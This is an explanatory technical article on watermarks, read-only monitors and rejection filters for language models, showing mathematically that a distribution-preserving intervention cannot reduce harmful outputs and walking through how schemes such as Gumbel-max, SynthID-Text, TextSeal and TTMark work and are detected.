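# Safety interventions that provably leave a model's output distribution unchanged

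## What an unchanged output distribution means, and why it cannot prevent harm

A distribution-preserving safety intervention is an addition to a language model that leaves the probability of every possible answer unchanged. The best-known examples are watermarks, which are statistical patterns in generated text that anyone with the secret key can test for. Google was watermarking its Gemini chatbot's answers this way by 2024, according to *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic has since adopted a version of the same scheme for its Claude models to comply with the European Union's AI Act, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

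Read-only monitors, which inspect prompts, outputs or internal activity and feed nothing back into generation, also leave the output probabilities unchanged. Rejection filters, which discard an unacceptable answer and then draw another or refuse, change the probabilities by an amount that is easy to compute. If an intervention provably leaves the probabilities unchanged, no experiment is needed to show that a single answer is on average exactly as good as before. However, harmful answers also remain just as likely.

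### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works with tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The serving software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. Anthropic gives the example of an unfinished sentence about a cold day, where "sugary" has almost no chance of coming next but "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, and a random number determines which one appears.

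Suppose only three tokens can follow: "grey" with probability 0.6, "overcast" with 0.3 and "damp" with 0.1. Sampling settings change these probabilities before the software draws a token. The software divides all the scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature below 1 favors the tokens that are already most likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Truncation removes unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens that together reach probability p. Applying top-k with k = 2 to the original probabilities removes "damp" and raises "grey" to 0.67 and "overcast" to 0.33.

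A claim that an intervention leaves a model's probabilities unchanged must specify which probabilities it means. Dathathri and colleagues define the distribution their watermark preserves as the one the software samples from after applying temperature and truncation. A provider who switched on a watermark and lowered the temperature on the same day could therefore truthfully call the watermark distortion-free, although users would receive noticeably different text. Anyone checking such a claim has to establish the settings first. On some services, users no longer control them. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, which leaves those settings to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from several older models that do accept them, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably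 carry the watermark if a user changes a setting from its default.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If "grey" has probability 0.6 and a full stop after "grey" has probability 0.5, the two-token answer "grey." has probability 0.3. A prompt's output distribution is the list of these answer probabilities, one for every possible answer to that prompt, under fixed sampling settings.

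### Entropy and total variation distance

Entropy measures how uncertain a draw is. For each token, multiply its probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

The three-token example has an entropy of 1.30 bits. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces it to 0.86 bits, and a draw whose result is certain has an entropy of zero. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), by Christ and Gunn, describes entropy as roughly the number of random bits the software uses to make the draw.

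The entropy of a whole answer is the sum of its next-token entropies, averaged over the answers the model could produce. It varies enormously with the prompt. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) contrast the question "Where is Mount Whitney?" with a request for a dreamy haiku about a Californian trail, which gives the model far more freedom. They also note that training a model to follow instructions tends to reduce that freedom. Within one long answer, the uncertainty is concentrated in a few places. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens from the model Qwen3-8B as it reasoned through competition mathematics. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is a little under one bit if the logarithm is natural, as is usual in machine learning. The model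 had almost no choice about most tokens in that sample, though other kinds of writing will differ.

Total variation distance, written TV(P, Q), measures how far apart an original distribution P and a new distribution Q are. It is the largest gap, over all events, between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. An event is any set of answers, such as "all answers that mention rain". The distance also equals half the sum of the absolute differences over individual answers. In the example, top-k truncation takes 0.1 of probability away from "damp" and spreads it over the other two tokens, so the distance is 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives a distance of 0.18.

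The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q measures how well someone could guess which of them an answer came from. Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin to choose P or Q, draws one answer from it, and shows the answer to a player who knows both distributions. The best possible player names the source correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2, a standard result that Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) restate in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*. A distance of 0.1 gives 55%, against 50% for a blind guess. In *SimpleMark*, a paper on watermarks that carry messages, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise use the distance as the greatest advantage any attacker could have in telling marked text from unmarked. They also rely on the data-processing inequality, by which no further processing of the answers can increase the distance between the two distributions.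 One can grade an answer, count its words, translate it or run it as code, and the results under P and Q will be at most as far apart as the answers were. If the distance is zero, the results have identical distributions, which is why the promise of an unchanged output distribution is so attractive to anyone worried about quality.

### Why preventing harm requires change

Let H be the set of answers to a prompt that count as harmful, by any chosen standard. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this setup in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, where a judge labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the risk of a prompt is the probability that the model's answer is labeled harmful.

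H is one of the events over which total variation distance takes its maximum. The gap at H cannot exceed the largest gap, so

TV(P, Q) ≥ P(H) − Q(H).

The right side of the inequality is the reduction in harm, and the left side is the disturbance to the distribution. If an intervention changes nothing, the left side is zero, so Q(H) cannot be smaller than P(H). The argument doesn't depend on any property of language models and holds for every choice of H, so a subtler definition of harm or a more ingenious mechanism will not change the result.

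If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000, eliminating the harm requires a distance of at least 0.001, and halving it requires at least 0.0005. An intervention with a distance of 0.0002 can at best lower the rate to 8 in 10,000. The inequality should not be read as an argument against safety measures that alter the distribution, because the change needed here is so small. With the smallest change that eliminates the harm, a player in the guessing game would be right 50.05% of the time, barely better than chance. More frequent harm requires a larger change. If a jailbreak (a prompt worded to defeat a model's safety training) succeeds 40% of the time, eliminating the harm requires moving the distribution for that prompt by at least 0.4.

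Harmful response rates as low as 1 in 1,000 still matter, because testing can easily miss responses that are hard to avoid once a model is in use. Angell and colleagues tested five small open-weight models, all trained by their developers to refuse, on 313 harmful requests, none of them jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely token at each step, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because an automated judge labeled the answers, and over 10,000 draws even a very low false positive rate would inflate them. The general pattern fits the argument in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues,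 2025) that a model can pass a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

If a service answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, it produces one harmful answer a day on average. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it produces a thousand. A distortion-free watermark doesn't change either average.

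### What remains possible

An intervention that preserves the distribution of texts can still change how the texts relate to something else, as some watermarks do. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues correlate the text with a secret random value. Someone who has the value can check for the correlation, while anyone else sees ordinary text. They concede that this looks impossible at first, since marked and unmarked text come from the same distribution. Anthropic compares the method to a board game in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random place, instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but a person with the list of moves and a table of pi could later work out where the moves came from. In *New constructions of pseudorandom codes*, Ghentiyala and Guruswami (2025) describe how to do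 this with a language model by rewriting the sampler to use fair coin flips, without changing any probability, and then replacing the flips with bits derived from a key.

The word "unchanged" is easy to misread here. In the weather example, suppose the provider chooses between only two possible keys by tossing a coin.

| Next token | Key A | Key B | Average over keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
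| overcast | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| damp | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Averaged over random keys, the watermarked output distribution exactly matches the original, which is what "distortion-free" means. Each individual key still produces a distribution at distance 0.2 from the original. Some gap of this kind is unavoidable. Kim and colleagues prove that if every key left the probabilities exactly as they were, the text would be statistically independent of the key, and a detector could not recover even one bit.

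If "damp" were the harmful token, key A would eliminate it and key B would double its probability. A provider could prevent the harm by deliberately choosing A, but the choice would no longer be random, so the average would no longer match the original distribution and the inequality would apply. A related guarantee, undetectability, means that no efficient test without the key can tell marked from unmarked output, even over many answers. A program that recognizes harmful answers is itself an efficient test, so if the watermark made those answers noticeably rarer, running the program would reveal the watermark.

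A monitor flags answers without altering them. An alert may lead a reviewer to close an account or warn a possible victim before anyone acts on the text. The inequality limits how often harmful answers occur but does not cover what people do next, so a monitor can reduce harm without changing the model's answers. If an alert blocks or rewrites an answer, the monitor becomes a filter and no longer leaves the answers unchanged.

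A rejection filter gives up the guarantee of an unchanged output distribution in order to prevent harmful answers. If it discards exactly the answers in H and redraws, it moves the distribution by P(H), the smallest distance the inequality permits. Real filters also discard some harmless answers, which increases the distance, and they let some harmful ones through.

| Measure | Distance from the original distribution | Harmful answers | What it provides |
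|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion-free watermark | Zero on average over keys, above zero for any one key | As frequent as before, on average over keys | A later test of where a text came from |
| Read-only monitor | Zero | As frequent as before | Knowledge on which people can act |
| Rejection filter that redraws | The probability of everything it discards | Rarer, if the filter recognizes them | Prevention |

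### Speed, price, privacy and usefulness

A proof that an intervention leaves a model's output probabilities unchanged doesn't establish its effect on anything else, such as speed, which has to be measured separately. Dathathri and colleagues timed the model Gemma 7B-IT at 15.527 milliseconds per token without Google's watermark and 15.615 with it, an increase of 0.57%. Anthropic says the watermark has a negligible effect on speed for Claude customers and doesn't change the price, because it produces no additional tokens. Both statements are plausible given Google's timings, but neither follows from the mathematics. A monitor that runs a second large model over every answer also leaves the output distribution unchanged, and it can cost far more.

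An unchanged output distribution does not guarantee privacy either. The most obvious way to recognize a model's text later is to store everything it generates and search the archive for a match. This does not alter generation, so it needs no proof that the distribution is unchanged, but it requires a record of all users' conversations, as Dathathri and colleagues object. Watermarking needs no archive, but it can still compromise privacy. The multi-bit schemes that Kim and colleagues study can embed a message in the text, such as a user identifier. Anthropic states that its own watermark carries no information about users or organizations. A customer could not infer this from the word "distortion-free", because it depends on how the watermark is designed.

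If the output distribution is unchanged, a single answer is as useful on average as before, because any score computed from it has the same average. But people often want several different answers, such as ten product names. The version of Google's watermark that preserves the distribution of each answer still causes some loss of diversity between answers, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. An unchanged distribution also preserves every existing fault, so a model that invented references before will keep inventing them at the same rate.

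### How small differences add up

Many measures guarantee a small distance instead of zero, and the same bound can be a much weaker guarantee when it applies to each token than when it applies to the whole answer. Kim and colleagues' scheme, for example, caps the disturbance at each generation step. If the cap is a total variation distance of 0.001 per token, the distance for a 500-token answer can be up to 0.5.

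Differences also accumulate across answers. Suppose each answer has distance d and an observer collects n independent answers. Kontorovich (2024) proved in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* that the distance between the two collections lies between d√n and dn, up to constant factors, and never exceeds 1. He also showed that no estimate based only on the per-answer distances can close this gap, because the growth depends on the kind of difference.

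Two changes with the same d = 0.001 can become detectable at very different rates. Suppose a filter removes a harm that used to occur 1 time in 1,000. A single harmful answer shows that the filter is absent, so the distance after n answers is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. It grows almost in proportion to n at first, to 0.10 after 100 answers, and reaches 0.63 after 1,000. Now suppose the probability of some harmless word choice shifts from 0.500 to 0.501. Ordinary random variation hides this shift, so the distance is only about 0.025 after 1,000 answers and takes roughly a million to reach 0.68. A formula from Avital and colleagues for yes-or-no events reproduces both rates of growth, up to constant factors.

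A user who reads a few dozen answers would not notice either change. A provider that serves millions of answers a day could detect both within a day, and so could a competitor who collected enough of them. Saying that a measure moves the distribution "by at most 0.001" therefore means little without specifying whether the bound applies per token or per answer, and how many answers someone might examine.

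If a watermark leaves the distribution of each answer unchanged, it also leaves the joint distribution of several answers unchanged, provided that the answers are independent. Reusing a watermark key makes them dependent. In the two-key example, "damp" has probability 0.1 on any single draw. Two independent draws would both give "damp" 1 time in 100, but two draws under one shared key do so 2 times in 100, because key B produces the word more often than key A. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) gives a general proof that a detectable watermark that preserves the distribution of one answer cannot preserve the joint distribution over repeated queries of the same prompt. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for reused keys.

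## Building a watermark that keeps each token's probability

A distortion-free watermark correlates the text with the key without making any text more or less likely. Kuditipudi and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of two tokens. Suppose the tokens are "yes" and "no", each with probability 0.5, and the key supplies a random number u between 0 and 1. The software outputs "yes" if u is at most 0.5 and "no" otherwise. Unmarked text is unrelated to u, so "yes" and "no" are each as likely to appear with u above 0.5 as below it.

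| Token and key | Marked text | Unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| "yes", u at most 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| "yes", u above 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| "no", u at most 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| "no", u above 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

"Yes" appears half the time in both columns, so only someone who knows u can tell marked text from unmarked. Over 20 such tokens, marked text always matches the tokens determined by u, while unmarked text matches all 20 about one time in a million.

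Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens with unequal probabilities, so a practical watermark needs a rule that turns random numbers into a token for any list of probabilities. *BiMark* (2025) restates the condition such a rule must meet, which comes from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*. If P is the model's list of probabilities and R(P) is the list after the watermark has used a random value, then

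average of R(P) over all random values = P

for every possible P. Dathathri and colleagues call this property single-token non-distortion, and it is the weakest of the guarantees they define. It covers one token at a time and leaves open what happens when the same random numbers come up again.

### Where the random numbers come from

Most schemes compute fresh numbers at each step by feeding the key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the key can recompute the function's output, which looks random to everyone else. Dathathri and colleagues used the last four tokens in SynthID-Text, the watermark in Google's Gemini, and Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) used the last three in *TextSeal*, a watermark from Meta. The detector needs only the key and the text, not the prompt or the model. But changing one word also changes the numbers the detector computes for the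 next few tokens, so those tokens no longer provide evidence of the watermark.

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this by drawing a long list of random numbers in advance and sharing it with the detector. Each answer starts at a random place in the list. The detector searches for the best alignment between the list and the text, so it can tolerate inserted and deleted words. A longer list makes this search slower.

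The proofs below assume the numbers are truly random. A hash-based scheme generates them with a pseudorandom function, and a weak function would undermine the guarantee even if the sampling rule were perfect.

### Red and green lists

An earlier kind of watermark changes the token probabilities. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues randomly divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step. They add a constant δ to the green tokens' scores before applying softmax, which multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^δ. The detector rebuilds the lists and counts green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, about half the tokens in ordinary text will be green, and watermarked text will contain noticeably more.

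Although the random choice of lists treats all tokens alike, the changes to their probabilities do not average out. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) show this in *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* with two tokens of probability 0.99 and 0.01. With δ = 2, a common setting, the likely token's probability rises only to 0.999 when it is green, because it is already close to 1, but falls to 0.931 when it is red. The average is 0.965, so the unlikely token now appears about 1 time in 28 instead of 1 in 100.

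Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the rule to have little effect where one token is nearly certain and a large effect where many tokens are plausible. This limits the harm to the text but doesn't eliminate it. According to Kuditipudi and colleagues, even a mild version of the scheme, with δ = 1 and a quarter of the vocabulary green, typically raises perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, by 5 to 10%.

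### The Gumbel-max rule

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working with OpenAI, proposed a rule that has no such bias. It gives every token in the vocabulary its own random number r between 0 and 1 and selects the token with the largest value of

r^(1/p)

where p is the token's probability. Suppose a sentence begins "The soup was" and three tokens can follow.

| Token | p | r | r^(1/p) | −ln(r)/p |
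|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.83 |
| salty | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| thin | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.55 |

The rule selects "salty". Although "hot" is more likely, its random number is too low. The exponent 1/p is larger for less likely tokens, which reduces their scores more. "Thin" has a higher random number than "hot", but raising 0.6 to the fifth power gives only about 0.08.

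The proof that this handicap is exactly right uses the last column. If r is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln(r) has an exponential distribution, which also describes the wait for an event that happens at random at a rate of once per minute. Dividing by p gives the wait for an event that happens at rate p. The token with the largest r^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(r)/p, so the rule picks the token with the shortest wait. When exponential waits are independent, the chance that a given one is shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates here are the token probabilities, which add up to 1, so the rule picks "hot" with probability 0.5, "salty" with 0.3 and "thin" with 0.2.

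The name comes from a third way of writing the same rule, which adds −ln(−ln(r)) to ln(p) for each token and picks the token with the largest sum. The added term follows a Gumbel distribution. Kuditipudi and colleagues call the rule exponential minimum sampling and use their list of random numbers in place of a hash.

Once the key and the preceding tokens are fixed, the rule always picks the same token. In the example, this key gives "salty" probability 1 instead of 0.3, a total variation distance of 0.7 from the model's own distribution. For the same reason, a repeated prompt produces the same answer every time unless the designer adds another source of variety.

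### Inverse transform sampling

A simpler rule needs only one random number for each token it selects. It places the candidate tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. "Hot" then occupies 0 to 0.5, "salty" 0.5 to 0.8 and "thin" 0.8 to 1. The rule draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose interval contains it. If u is 0.62, the result is "salty". The chance that u lands in an interval equals the interval's length, so the rule preserves every token's probability.

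This is a standard way to sample from any distribution, but it makes the watermark hard to detect. A detector given the token "salty" and the value u = 0.62 can't check whether they match, because it doesn't have the interval the model assigned to "salty".

Kuditipudi and colleagues solve this by shuffling the vocabulary into an order that is also part of the key. If the order is "thin", "hot", "salty", the intervals become 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 1, and a u of 0.62 now selects "hot". The proof still holds because it depends only on the intervals' lengths. A low u tends to select a token near the start of the shuffled order and a high u tends to select one near the end, so the detector can compare u with the token's position without using the probabilities.

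A token's place in the vocabulary ordering only roughly indicates where its interval lay, so the evidence is weaker. In tests on the models OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, Kuditipudi and colleagues needed two to three times as many tokens with inverse transform sampling as with the Gumbel-max rule to reach comparable confidence. However, the key for inverse transform sampling stores only one number per position, instead of one for every token in the vocabulary.

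The Gumbel-max rule and inverse transform sampling have the same average distribution, but they use different random numbers and usually select different tokens under the same key, so a detector built for one will not work for the other. Sander and colleagues describe the two as equivalent, which is true only of their average distribution.

### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text selects tokens by a knockout tournament. In the simplest, one-round version, the sampler draws two candidates from the model's distribution, possibly the same token twice. The key assigns each token in the vocabulary a random value g of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher g wins, and a fair coin breaks ties.

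The resulting probabilities follow from a short calculation. If one candidate is x and its opponent is y, then x wins with probability 1 when g(x) is higher, 0 when it is lower and ½ when they are equal. For values of 0 and 1, a single expression covers all three cases:

(1 + g(x) − g(y)) / 2

Token x can be either of the two candidates, which contributes a factor of 2. Multiplying by the probability of drawing x and averaging over the opponents gives

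new p(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average of g under the model's own probabilities. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, arrive at the same formula from a different direction.

Suppose the key assigns 1 to "hot" and 0 to the other two tokens. Then ḡ is 0.5, the probability of "hot" rises to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the other two probabilities halve to 0.15 and 0.10. The three tokens have eight equally likely assignments of g.

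| g for hot, salty, thin | hot | salty | thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The averages match the original probabilities exactly. This holds in general because g(x) and ḡ both average ½ over random keys, so they cancel and leave p(x).

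One round can at most double a token's probability, which gives a fairly weak signal, so Dathathri and colleagues generally ran 30 rounds, which they call layers, each with its own independent values of g. Running this tournament literally would take 2³⁰ candidates, or about a billion. The software can avoid drawing them by applying the formula to the whole list of probabilities once per layer. If the second layer gives "hot" a 0 and the others a 1, the probabilities change from 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 to 0.56, 0.26 and 0.18. Each layer preserves the previous layer's probabilities on average, so the full tournament also preserves the model's distribution on average.

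The guarantee depends on having exactly two candidates per match. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. In a match between three candidates, the likely token wins with probability 0.999 if it alone has a g of 1, 0.729 if only its rival does, and 0.9 if their values are equal. The average over the g values is 0.882, so the likely token's probability falls, much as it does under red and green lists. With two candidates, the first two figures become 0.99 and 0.81, and the average is exactly 0.9. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as a separate, distortionary setting for cases where detection matters more than quality. Knowing that a provider uses SynthID-Text is therefore not enough to tell whether its watermark is distortion-free.

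### Reweighting schemes

Tournament sampling changes the token probabilities and then draws from them, and several academic schemes do this more directly. In the γ-reweight rule of Hu and colleagues, the sampler uses the key to shuffle the tokens, then lays their probabilities end to end on the line from 0 to 1. It discards the first half of the line and doubles whatever probability lies in the second half.

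With the order "hot", "salty", "thin", the first half contains exactly "hot", so the probabilities become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. With the reverse order, the first half contains "thin" and "salty", so "hot" gets probability 1. The two lists average to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again. The same pairing proves the general case, because each order doubles whatever its reverse discards, and the two orders are equally likely.

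DiPmark, the scheme of Wu and colleagues, lets the size of the change be adjusted. It removes the first α of the line, leaves the middle alone and doubles the last α, where α can be anything up to one half. With α = 0.2, the original order gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the reverse order gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The two still average to the model's original probabilities. A smaller α keeps each key's distribution closer to the model's but weakens the signal.

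The two schemes differ more in how they detect the mark. Hu and colleagues compare the likelihood of the text with and without the watermark, which requires the prompt and the model's probabilities. Wu and colleagues treat tokens near the end of the shuffled order as green and count them, so detection needs only the text and the key. Their detector checked 1,000 sequences from LLaMA-2 in 90 seconds, at least four times as fast as the distribution-preserving alternatives they tested. *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced MCmark, which belongs to the same family and leaves a stronger signal.

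### How a detector adds up the evidence

A detector for the Gumbel-max rule recomputes r for each token that actually appears in the text and adds up

S = −Σ ln(1 − r)

A token with a higher r contributes more. "Salty" has an r of 0.8 and contributes 1.61, while a token with an r of 0.4 would contribute 0.51.

If someone wrote the text without the key, r is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each term has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum over T tokens follows a Gamma distribution with mean T and standard deviation √T. Because this distribution is known exactly, the operator can choose the false positive rate in advance. For 100 tokens, unmarked text scores above 125 about 1% of the time and above 149 about once in 100,000 times. The calculation requires independent terms, so the detector must count each combination of context and token only once. Sander and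 colleagues tested their version on a million Wikipedia passages and found that the actual false positive rate never exceeded the intended one.

In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high random numbers, because a high number makes a token more likely to be chosen. The average r of a chosen token with probability p is 1/(1 + p), which is 0.83 for "thin" and 0.67 for "hot". Averaged over the three tokens, the expected contribution to the score is 1.78, compared with 1 in unmarked text. Twenty-five tokens with this much uncertainty would score about 45, whereas unmarked text of that length would average 25 and exceed 38 about 1% of the time.

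A nearly certain token provides far less evidence. If the choice lies between tokens of probability 0.99 and 0.01, the expected contribution is 1.05. The surplus over 1 is about a sixteenth of what it was in the soup example. Since the total surplus grows in proportion to T and the random variation only in proportion to √T, equally strong evidence would take roughly 260 times as many tokens. Sander and colleagues give a general lower bound on the expected score of marked text,

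T + (π²/6 − 1) × H

where H is the entropy of the text, measured with natural logarithms. Each additional bit of entropy adds at least 0.45 to the expected score. Long texts can still be hard to detect if the model had little choice, as it did for about half the tokens in the mathematical reasoning that Wang and colleagues analyzed.

No distortion-free scheme can reliably mark text whose tokens are all highly predictable. Kuditipudi and colleagues define a text's watermark potential as 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. They prove that as the potential approaches zero, the false positive rate and the rate of missed watermarks must add up to nearly 1, the total that random guessing gives. The average potential was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B when they continued news-like text, but only 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, when it answered typical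 requests. Watermarks are therefore likely to be harder to detect in text from chat models.

SynthID-Text has a different score, the average of the g values over all tokens and layers. Unmarked text averages ½. After one layer, the expected value for the chosen token is

½ + ¼ × (1 − Σp²)

The expression in brackets is the probability that two candidates drawn from the model are different tokens. In the soup example this is 0.62, which gives an expected g of 0.655. If the two candidates are the same token, the match leaves no evidence. Each layer also uses up some of the entropy, so later layers contribute less, and adding more eventually stops helping.

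### Why the strongest schemes are deterministic

*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* treats choosing a watermark as maximizing the expected detection score under a limit on distortion. Different limits lead to different existing schemes. If the limit is on how far each key's distribution may move from the model's, the result is either red and green lists or a single tournament layer, depending on the distance measure. If only the average over keys must match the model's distribution, and the scores are Gumbel-distributed, the result is the Gumbel-max rule.

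Gloaguen and colleagues prove that an optimal scheme with a limit only on the average must be deterministic for a given key. The Gumbel-max rule's lack of variety therefore follows from its strength, and a designer who wants more variety has to accept weaker evidence. They also show that the rule is the most powerful distortion-free scheme for detectors that add up Gumbel scores. The theorem doesn't cover other kinds of score, so it doesn't settle whether Gumbel-max or tournament sampling is easier to detect in practice.

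Experiments disagree on whether SynthID-Text or Gumbel-max is easier to detect. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect at the same text length, especially when entropy was low. Sander and colleagues cite a later large comparison in which Gumbel-max performed much better. In their own test on long reasoning texts, the two performed almost equally, with the average strength of evidence corresponding to a false-positive chance of about 1 in 10¹⁵ for Gumbel-max and 1 in 10¹⁴ for SynthID-Text. These studies used different models, numbers of layers and scoring functions, so a developer choosing between the two would do better to test both on the intended model and settings than to rely on either ranking.

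### TextSeal: two keys and weighted evidence

TextSeal keeps the Gumbel-max rule and restores some variety by using two keys. At each step the sampler picks a key at random, by default the main key 90% of the time and the second key 10%. Both keys preserve the token's probability on average, so the mixture does too. The text doesn't show which key produced a given token, so the detector scores each token under both keys and adds the scores with the same 90/10 weights. This reduces the ratio of signal to random variation by about 10%, and a text would have to be 22% longer to make up for it. Using the two keys equally would give the most variety but require twice as many tokens as using one key.

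The two keys also suit speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by letting a smaller one draft several tokens that the large one accepts or replaces. TextSeal uses one key for drafted tokens and the other for replacements. In tests on three sizes of Qwen 3.5, the watermark did not change the share of drafts that the large model accepted. It added about 0.07 milliseconds per token, at most 0.3% of generation time, compared with 0.4 to 1.1% for a ten-layer SynthID-Text on the same hardware.

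Much of TextSeal's advantage in detection seems to come from weighting. Its detector runs a language model over the text to estimate the entropy at each token, then gives more weight to tokens where the generator had several plausible options. Without weighting, the median text in one test had about a 1 in 60,000 probability of scoring so high by chance. Weighting with a compressed 0.8-billion-parameter model lowered this to about 1 in 1.6 million, and weighting with the full 27-billion-parameter generator lowered it to about 1 in 160 million. The small model needed 1.4 gigabytes of graphics memory and the large one 50. Sander and colleagues compared this weighted detector with an unweighted one for SynthID-Text, so their finding that TextSeal "strictly dominates" SynthID-Text reflects the detector as well as the sampling rule.

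TextSeal can also find a marked passage inside a longer document. It scores windows of different lengths, corrects for the number of windows tested and combines the best ones. When Sander and colleagues placed 400 marked tokens in a document of 12,000, this search found them with a chance of error below 1 in 10,000. A test on the whole document failed to reach even the 1% level once the document was about 4,000 tokens long.

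Sander and colleagues trained a small student model on about 2,000 marked solutions to mathematics problems and then scored its predictions with the teacher's key. The predictions were skewed toward tokens with high random numbers, and the odds of this happening by chance were below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. SynthID-Text and plain Gumbel-max also left clear traces. The guarantee still holds, because it averages over many keys and all of the training text came from the same ones. A provider could use this effect to detect that a competitor has trained on its outputs. Anyone who trains on marked text is using data with a systematic bias, even though the watermark is distortion-free.

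### TTMark: marking two tokens at once

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TTMARK*, address low entropy by marking pairs of tokens instead of single tokens. They begin with a ceiling on what any distortion-free watermark can achieve, provided that its score has the same mean and variance for every unmarked token. Measured in standard deviations of the unmarked score, the expected evidence per token cannot exceed

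Σ √(p(1 − p))

In the soup example, the ceiling is 1.36. The Gumbel-max rule reaches 0.78 and a single tournament layer reaches 0.31. The proof does not guarantee that a practical scheme can reach the ceiling. When the two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the ceiling falls to 0.20, so a better rule for single tokens cannot help much where one token is nearly certain.

A pair of tokens offers more choice than a single token. Suppose each token has a low entropy h and the evidence from one marking step is proportional to its entropy. A text of T tokens contains T/2 pairs with about 2h of entropy each, so the total signal stays the same. But the detector adds up half as many terms, which reduces the random variation by a factor of √2 and improves the ratio of signal to variation by about 41%. This figure is an approximation for low entropy, and the actual gain can vary between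 texts.

To mark a pair, the sampler needs the probability of every possible second token after every possible first token. Running the model separately for each first token would be slow, so Chen and colleagues process all the candidate first tokens that survive truncation in one pass and prevent them from influencing one another. The sampler can then apply existing rules such as SynthID-Text or DiPmark to each pair as if it were a single token from a much larger vocabulary, and the average probability of every pair stays the same.

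The table shows the share of marked texts that the detector recognized at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The first two columns of results come from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct continuing web text. The last column comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writing book reports with its recommended, more restrictive settings, which left fewer than two candidate tokens per step on average. The versions of DiPmark and MCmark tested here apply several layers.

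| Watermark | 200 tokens, single → pairs | 400 tokens, single → pairs | Restrictive settings, single → pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPmark | 23.9% → 47.2% | 46.8% → 81.7% | 0% → 2% |
| SynthID-Text | 50.3% → 73.2% | 80.1% → 97.7% | 8% → 20% |
| MCmark | 54.0% → 81.8% | 83.5% → 98.5% | 5% → 28% |

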